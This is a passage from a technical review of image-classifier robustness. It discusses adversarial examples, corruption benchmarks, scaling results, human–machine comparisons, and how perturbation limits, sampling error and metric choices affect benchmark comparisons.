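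Later experiments partly fit this account. Jang and Tong tested their networks on stripes of different widths and found that blur training shifted the networks' strongest responses towards broad stripes. The same training helped with noise but not with fog or contrast, as the account predicts. Rusak and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on the full ImageNet-C and also found that the training did the most damage on fog and contrast. But these networks also did slightly worse on elastic transformation and JPEG compression, and their average score fell even when the noise types were excluded. Frequency therefore explains where adversarial training did the most damage, but it does not explain all of the damage.

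A result from Yin and colleagues themselves is harder for the frequency account to explain. They trained a network on low-frequency noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption, and its accuracy on fog got worse. If frequency were the only factor, the training should have helped. Two corruptions with the same frequencies can evidently pose different problems. Fog also lowers the contrast of whatever lies behind it, which added noise does not do.

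#### When networks start to depend on fine detail

Networks seem to learn coarse patterns before fine ones. If fine detail causes their failures, a half-trained network might be more robust in some respects than a finished one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found this in the early layers of a network, which process the picture first. These layers' responses to clean and corrupted versions of the same pictures were most similar early in training and gradually became less so.

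They then froze the early layers partway through training while the later layers kept learning, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the early layers to a previous state instead, and letting them change only slowly from then on, raised it to 43.1%. Neither method trains the network on corrupted images, so the gains can't come from practice with them.

This is good evidence that ordinary training discards some useful robustness. It is less clear that fine detail is the reason, because much else in a network changes during training. The gains are also modest. Tuned Gaussian noise raised accuracy by ten points overall and by nearly five on corruptions other than noise.

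### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable to attack because they learn the data too well. Photographs contain patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice, and a tiny change can reverse some of them. By contrast, all the explanations so far attribute a network's failures to a weakness in what it has learned.

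For two categories, write $y = +1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs. A feature $f$ is a number that a network computes from a picture. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

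Suppose ear shape gives +3 for cats and −3 for dogs, while a faint fur pattern gives +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. An attacker who can move either number by 0.2 can reduce a cat's ear value only to 2.8, which still indicates a cat, but can change its fur value to −0.1, the value for a dog. The fur pattern is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

#### Training on labels that look wrong

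To test whether such features are really predictive, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that would be useless to a person:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a different category, such as "frog".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network labels it a frog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "frog". To a person it is a mislabelled dog.
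4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

With new categories chosen at random, the second network labelled 63.3% of the clean test photographs correctly. In a stricter version, every dog in the training set was relabelled as a frog, every cat as a deer and so on, so the visible features always matched the wrong category. A network that relied on those features would call a real dog a frog and score close to 0%. The network actually scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the small alterations must have contained real information about the new categories.

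The result also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. If both learned the same fragile patterns from similar photographs, a change that reverses these patterns will cause both to misclassify the image.

#### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. In one, Goh pointed out that a small change can also shift robust features slightly towards the new label, which would let ordinary visible information leak into the training set. He found evidence of this when the new labels were random, but little in the stricter version of the experiment, so the main conclusion still held.

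Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are bugs. He designed an attack that fools a network without adding features that help identify the new category. A second network trained on those pictures learned nothing that helped it classify clean pictures. Fragile features can therefore explain many adversarial examples, but not every possible one.

Wallace questioned what the second network in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues had learned. He trained networks only on pictures that another network had mislabelled, without adversarial changes, and they too could classify ordinary pictures. A network's wrong answers evidently pass on much of what it has learned. On this reading, the second network was copying the first through its mistakes, which makes the result less surprising. The copying still works only if the information is in the pictures.

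The account explains little about why people don't rely on the same patterns. People may be unable to see them, or may see them but give them little weight. Subtle adversarial changes shift people's choices slightly, which suggests the second explanation for at least some patterns. Fragile features also explain attacks better than they explain corruptions, because random noise isn't directed at specific features.

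### More data and larger models

If the causes lie in limited training data or limited networks, scale should help. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that it does, but that model size and data contribute very differently. The drop of 3.2 points in attack success rate that went with ten times as many training images is hard to interpret, because data and model size had a correlation of 0.59. A joint formula tries to separate their effects. With $D$ for the number of training images and $N$ for the number of parameters, the predicted rate in per cent is

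$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million images, the formula gives 33.8%. Training on ten times as many images lowers this only to 33.3%, but using ten times as many parameters lowers it to 21.2%. Almost all of the apparent benefit of more data disappears once the formula includes model size.

Data still matters, but the formula mixes its amount with its quality, because the largest datasets in the comparison came from the web with little selection. Among CLIP models of the same design, those with more training images were almost always more robust. The 2021 comparison of people and models likewise found large training sets to be the clearest advantage. The formula can't show how much data and size each contribute, because it is based on only 36 models, which also differ in many other ways.

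The study's formula describes robustness to image changes chosen without regard to the model, such as corruptions and coloured masks, because the study, despite its title, did not use attacks that target a model's weak points. For gradient attacks, the best evidence on scale comes from adversarially trained networks. Larger ones generally do better under AutoAttack, but Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formulas predict slow progress and a ceiling near 90% on CIFAR-10.

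The study also tested six people on photographs covered by its hardest mask. They chose from ten categories without a time limit and stayed above 93% accuracy even when the mask was at its strongest, where the best of five models reached about 87%. The two models that came closest to people were a medium-sized DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 trained on similar masks. The largest DINOv2, the most robust model overall, wasn't among the five, so the test doesn't show whether larger models close this gap.

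#### More accurate models and human grouping

Scale could also make models more accurate without making them see as people do. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with people on tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people group parts of a scene into wholes. The models had to:

- recognise objects from filled silhouettes;
- pick the odd one out of three coloured marks;
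- count the differently coloured series in a field of dots;
- pick the odd one out of three photographed objects.

Only the silhouettes allowed a comparison of accuracy with error consistency, which measures how much mistakes overlap beyond chance. On these images, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of the 34 were as consistent with people as people were with one another. All four were commercial models that outsiders can't download, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median error consistency of the other 30 was 78% of the human level.

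The paper's title overstates its findings. Accuracy and consistency had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so more accurate models tended to be slightly more like people, with many exceptions. The measure itself probably produced some of those exceptions. People label about 75% of silhouettes correctly, which limits their consistency with a 95% accurate model to at most about 0.27. A large gap in accuracy therefore constrains the measure, although Athreya and Malladi say that accuracy does not. The test also used only 80 silhouettes, whereas Klein and colleagues recommend 1,000 pictures.

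The two odd-one-out tasks avoid this limit because they compare models' answers directly with people's. The models rank differently on the two tasks. DINOv2 was the best of the image-only networks at grouping colours as people do but only average at grouping objects, while CLIP was the best on objects but unremarkable on colours. Across all four tasks, the correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. A larger or more accurate model may therefore become more human in one respect but not in another.

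### Unequal test conditions

People and networks may also get different results because of how they were tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applied a distinction that psychologists use for children and animals, between performance (what someone does in a particular test) and competence (what they are able to do in principle). For example, a child who understands an idea may still fail a question about it because the words are unfamiliar. Similarly, people and networks could share an ability but perform differently because they were tested under unequal conditions.

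Firestone's main example is adversarial images. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, but the eye can't register a change of one or two brightness levels. People may be unaffected by such changes because they can't see them, rather than because of how they recognise objects. He recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits and matching the tasks as closely as possible.

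Several experiments have already made conditions more alike for people and networks. Elsayed and colleagues matched the first stage of their networks to human vision and limited people's viewing time. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* had people guess the machine's label instead of naming the object. The 16-category experiments gave people and networks the same answer options and showed people each image only briefly. The six people who saw the geometric masks, however, had unlimited time, and a time limit might reduce their lead.

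The choice of pictures can also make the comparison unequal. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test of eight networks on objects seen from unusual angles. The networks' accuracy was 70% to 80% on ordinary photographs, but most scored below 20% on the unusual angles, although the published examples are easy for people. However, a program had searched for angles that fooled networks, and nobody ran a similar search for angles that fool people.

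Wichmann and Geirhos don't accept that the difference on adversarial images is only a matter of conditions. By changing the pixels of a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range, they could make a ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. They conjecture that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile, but concede that the usual attacks can't test this, partly because people's answers vary from one look to the next. Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it would also be true if people just see tiny changes poorly.

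Unequal conditions are a much weaker explanation of the failures on noise. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained in 2018 had the same 16 answer options and the same image size in every test. Their accuracy was high on the distortions they were trained on, but it still fell to between 11% and 14% on a type of noise absent from their training.

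## Comparing scores from different benchmarks

Comparisons between networks, like those between networks and people, can mislead when the test conditions differ. In 2021, Tang and colleagues found vision transformers more robust to attack than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues found no such advantage. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attributes the conflict to the different values of $\varepsilon$ in the two studies. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, tests 55 ImageNet networks under the same attacks and on the same altered or newly collected images.

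### Converting epsilon between norms and image sizes

If an attack changes each of the $d$ numbers in a picture by $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

so it depends on how many numbers the picture contains:

| | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per colour picture | 3,072 | 150,528 |
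| Usual $\ell_\infty$ limit | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| $\ell_2$ size if every number changes by that limit | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Typical change per number at an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels |

The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, but it allows changes 3.5 times as large in $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 is a serious test on CIFAR-10, but on an ImageNet picture it allows a root-mean-square change of only a third of a brightness level. To allow the same root-mean-square change on both datasets, an evaluator would have to multiply the CIFAR-10 $\ell_2$ limit by 7, the ratio of the image widths, which gives 3.5.

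Even then, the two tests would not be equally hard, because ImageNet has 100 times as many categories and its pictures are more detailed. Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on small images carry over to larger ones, though their evidence is about how easily a program can detect an attack, not robust accuracy.

Converting between norms on the same picture is no easier. For any change,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

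A CIFAR-10 network that withstands every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 8/255 also withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which is a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. Conversely, a network that withstands every $\ell_2$ change up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to about 2.3/255, compared with the usual 8/255. A network may be robust beyond these guarantees, but only a separate attack can measure that.

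Scionis and colleagues found that rankings can change with the perturbation limit, even when the norm and dataset are the same. Liu and colleagues compared two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152, one trained at a limit of 4/255 and the other at 16/255. At a test limit of 4/255, the version trained at 4/255 has a robust accuracy of 46.7%, compared with 41.0% for the other. At a test limit of 8/255, the version trained at 16/255 has the higher robust accuracy.

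Scores also depend on the units in which the attack limit is applied. Many networks first rescale each colour by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 for ImageNet pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. If an evaluator applies the limit of 4/255 after this step, the attack can change each colour value by only about 0.9 levels instead of 4, and the network will look much more robust than it is.

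### Sampling error in robust accuracy

AutoAttack takes so much computation that Liu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 random validation images instead of all 50,000. With $p$ for the measured accuracy and $n$ for the number of images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images, the interval extends 3.0 points either way. It shrinks to 1.0 point with 10,000 images and grows to nearly 14 points with 50, the number used in the RobustBench demonstration described at the start. The interval accounts only for the random choice of images, not for the possibility that a stronger attack would lower the score.

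The two most robust networks in ARES-Bench are ConvNeXt-L, which is convolutional, and Swin-L, a transformer:

| Network | Clean accuracy, all 50,000 images | Clean accuracy, 1,000 images | AutoAttack at 4/255, 1,000 images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 78.8% | 60.1% | 57.1% to 63.1% |
| Swin-L | 78.7% | 79.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% to 65.3% |

RobustBench ranks and distributes both networks. Reznik and colleagues used its copies to repeat the tests on the same 1,000 images and confirmed the ARES-Bench figures. This rules out a mistake in running the attack, but it can't reduce the sampling error, because the images were the same.

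Either network's score could differ by more than four points by chance on a different sample of 1,000 images. The ARES-Bench sample also seems slightly easy. Of the benchmark's 19 adversarially trained networks, 17 are more accurate on the sample than on the full validation set, and the average difference is 0.8 points. A leaderboard score a point or two below the same network's ARES-Bench score would therefore not contradict it.

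#### Comparing two networks on the same images

Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points. If the two scores came from separate samples, the interval for this lead would extend 4.3 points either way, and the lead could easily be chance. But both networks faced the same images, so the pictures that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the difference. Write $b$ for the number of pictures that only Swin-L labels correctly under attack, and $c$ for the number that only ConvNeXt-L does. The lead and its standard error are

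$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A lead of 2.2 points on 1,000 pictures means that $b - c$ is 22. The precision depends on $b + c$, the number of pictures on which only one network is right:

| $b + c$ | $b$ | $c$ | 95% interval for Swin-L's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 19 | 0.7 to 3.7 points |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 0.2 to 4.2 points |
| 200 | 111 | 89 | −0.6 to 5.0 points |
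| 476 | 249 | 227 | −2.1 to 6.5 points |

The last row shows what to expect if the two networks' mistakes were unrelated, in which case testing both on the same images is no more precise than using separate samples. Networks trained on the same photographs usually share many mistakes, so the true $b + c$ is probably much lower. Swin-L's lead is statistically significant if $b + c$ is below about 126. The two accuracies alone don't determine $b$ and $c$, but anyone with the results for each image could easily count them.

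### How far the kinds of robustness go together

One benchmark could stand in for the others if networks that resist attacks also coped well with blur and new photographs. Croce and colleagues found some support for this in the CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench distributes. At the time, RobustBench had 39 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 17 trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and 7 trained to resist corruptions. They tested these networks on corrupted images, a newly collected test set and pictures from a different source. Higher robust accuracy went with higher accuracy on all three.

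Higher robust accuracy also tended to go with higher clean accuracy, so these networks may simply have been better in general. The same may be true for ImageNet. Among the 19 adversarially trained networks in the ARES-Bench tables, accuracy under AutoAttack has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ImageNet-C score and 0.97 with clean accuracy, calculated from the published figures. Larger and newer designs do better on all three measures.

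The picture changes when the design stays the same and only the training differs. Liu and colleagues report these scores for ConvNeXt-L:

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| ObjectNet | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 41.3% | 14.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.1% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet-C (100 minus mCE) | 55.4 | 40.7 |

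Adversarial training improves accuracy on renditions and sketches but reduces it on every kind of photograph in the table. Two adversarially trained networks can therefore rank in the same order on AutoAttack and ImageNet-C, even though adversarial training lowered the accuracy of both on ImageNet-C.

In the largest comparison, *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet networks and divided every robustness score by clean accuracy. They found no statistically significant rank correlation between robustness to attacks and either robustness to corruptions or robustness on a group of drawings, renditions and stylised pictures. With 326 networks, a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant, so both correlations must have been weaker than that.

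Part of this result may come from one group of networks. Hesse and colleagues include 19 designs trained with each of three modern recipes, called A1, A2 and A3, which apparently account for 57 of the 326 networks. On average, these networks keep 32% to 47% of their clean accuracy under attack but only 4% to 6% on ImageNet-C, where the same designs with standard training keep 50%. Such low scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that a ResNet-50 with modern training was clearly more accurate on ImageNet-C than an ordinary one. The recipes aren't identical, but a gap this large may point to a difference in how the images were prepared. If so, these 57 networks would make the relationship between the two kinds of robustness look weaker than it is.

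#### The size of the training limit

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results on adversarial training and corruptions. Earlier researchers had mostly taken published robust networks as they were, without adjusting the $\varepsilon$ used in training. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with different $\ell_\infty$ limits and tested them on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C:

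| Training limit | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 74.5% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% |
| 8/255 | 73.8% |

Training with a small limit makes the network less sensitive to changes and lowers clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.1% to 93.3%. With a larger limit, the loss of clean accuracy cancels out the benefit. The most attack-resistant network is therefore not the best one for corrupted images, and the correlation between the two kinds of robustness in any collection of networks depends on their training limits.

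The benefit of adversarial training almost disappears on larger images. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy on corrupted images, the best $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training 47.7% and the best $\ell_2$ adversarial training 48.4%. Kireev and colleagues had tuned the perturbation limit for each method, so a poor choice of limit does not explain the small gain.

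Robust accuracy can indicate which of several similarly trained networks will classify corrupted images more accurately. It is a poor guide when the networks were trained with different methods, and developers usually want to compare training methods.

### Resizing, cropping and file storage

A classifier's score can depend on whether images are corrupted before or after they are resized. Suppose a program adds independent noise of 40 levels to every pixel of a photograph 448 pixels wide, then shrinks it to 224 pixels. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, the noise falls to 20 levels. If the program shrinks the photograph before adding the noise, the noise stays at 40 levels. Shrinking also reduces blur, so a blur that spreads over eight pixels of the large picture spreads over only four in the small one. Packages such as *imagecorruptions* accept pictures of any size, so "Gaussian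 noise, severity 3" can refer to either test.

Cropping images twice causes a different problem. Test programs usually shrink an ImageNet photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut out the central 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet-C pictures have already gone through this step. If the program repeats it, it enlarges each picture to 256 pixels and cuts off the edges again, which removes 23% of the picture's area and slightly blurs the rest.

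The size of a network's input affects the strength of an adversarial attack. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 6.1 for an input 224 pixels wide and 10.4 for one 384 pixels wide. Even so, some adversarially trained networks become more robust when they receive larger images than they were trained on.

Saving a picture can weaken or remove an attack. Ordinary image files store whole brightness levels, so any change smaller than half a level disappears. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, moves each pixel value by 0.33 levels, so saving the file would erase it. JPEG compression discards more detail. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 10, a faint pattern of strength 4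 becomes 0. This removes some of the fine noise added by an attack or a noise corruption, but the rounding also adds distortion. Two laboratories can therefore get different scores for the same attack if one passes the altered pixel values directly to the network and the other saves them as JPEG files first.

### Errors in the test labels

Besides pictures with several valid labels, ImageNet contains some that are simply mislabelled. ImageNet-Real is a revised set of labels for the validation images that accepts several answers where appropriate. Liu and colleagues scored their networks with both sets of labels, and some pairs changed places:

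| Network | Original labels | ImageNet-Real |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, ordinary training | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| XCiT-M, adversarial training | 74.1% | 81.3% |

ViT-L scores 1.1 points higher than XCiT-M with the original labels and 1.5 points lower with the revised ones. Each network's answers were the same in both comparisons, so evidently more of XCiT-M's apparent mistakes than ViT-L's were acceptable answers.

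Label errors also lower robust accuracy, because a network that gives the true answer for a wrongly labelled picture is marked wrong before the attack begins. Suppose a network would score 80% on clean images and 50% under attack if all labels were correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of how hard the pictures are, and the network never happens to give the wrong label, its scores fall to 76% and 47.5%. The drop between them shrinks from 30 points to 28.5, but their ratio remains 62.5% because both scores come from the same pictures. Label errors would still distort the ratio if researchers compared ImageNet with a new collection whose labels have a different error rate.

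### The choice of summary metric

An absolute score gives the accuracy a user can expect on altered images. The drop is clean accuracy minus this score, and the ratio is the score divided by clean accuracy. Relative mCE also measures a drop, but uses error rates instead of accuracy. The drop favours networks like AlexNet, which have little clean accuracy to lose. The ratio avoids this, but a network with a high ratio can still have low accuracy on altered images.

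Choosing between relative and absolute accuracy can reverse a comparison, as it does in Hesse and colleagues' results for adversarial training. On the drawings, renditions and stylised pictures, 11 adversarially trained networks keep an average of 63% of their clean accuracy, compared with 60% for their ordinary counterparts. But their clean accuracy averages only 74%, compared with 82%. Multiplying the averages gives an absolute accuracy of about 47% for the adversarially trained networks and 49% for the ordinary ones.

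Papers also define "attack success rate" in different ways. If a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 500 after it, the attack has succeeded on 300 images. That is 37.5% of the images the network first labelled correctly, but 30% of all images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses the first definition, while Lorenz and colleagues divide by all images.

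#### Averaging over corruption types

Croce and colleagues rank networks by their plain average accuracy over all corruption types and severities, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich use mCE. The following invented example has only two types of corruption, but AlexNet's error rates are the real ones:

| | Model A | Model B | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under changed brightness | 30% | 40% | 56.5% |
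| Error under impulse noise | 70% | 58% | 92.3% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 50% | **51%** | |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | **64.5%** | 66.8% | |
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 80% | |
| Drop from clean accuracy (lower is better) | **26 points** | 29 points | |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | **65.8%** | 63.8% | |

Model B has the higher average accuracy because its 12-point lead on noise outweighs its 10-point deficit on brightness. mCE reverses the order because it weights each point on brightness about 1.6 times as heavily as a point on noise. Model A also scores better on drop and ratio because it starts from a lower clean accuracy. Each model's predictions are the same in every row, and someone choosing between the two would do better to consider whether they expect noise or bright light than to pick a metric.

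Some tables make the metrics look more alike than they are. For example, ARES-Bench lists 100% minus mCE in the same columns as accuracies, although mCE is not an error rate.

Any average can hide a loss, such as the lower accuracy on fog and contrast changes that Yin and colleagues found after training on Gaussian noise. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is lowered more by uneven scores. Scores of 20% and 90% have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 42%, so they rank above two scores of 50% by the ordinary average and below them by the geometric mean.

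### What to report with a robustness score

*RoBIC* (2021), which introduces a further benchmark for attacks, repeats a complaint common in the field that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images. It adds that papers rarely state the attack's settings, although its strength depends on them. To make a score comparable with others, its authors need to state:

- **The images:** the dataset and version, the number of images, which ones they are and, ideally, the network's result on each.
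- **The labels:** original or revised, and whether more than one answer can be correct.
- **The preparation:** the input size, the cropping, whether corruption came before or after resizing, and the file format of any saved images.
- **The attack:** the norm, $\varepsilon$ and its units, the software version, the number of steps and restarts, and any adaptation to the defence.
- **The corruptions:** the software package, the types and severities, and whether similar alterations appeared in training. For web-scale models, the last point may be impossible to establish.
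- **The metric:** its formula, what it divides by, and the clean accuracy and separate scores from which a reader could calculate a different one.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval for each score and, when two networks faced the same images, a paired interval for the difference.
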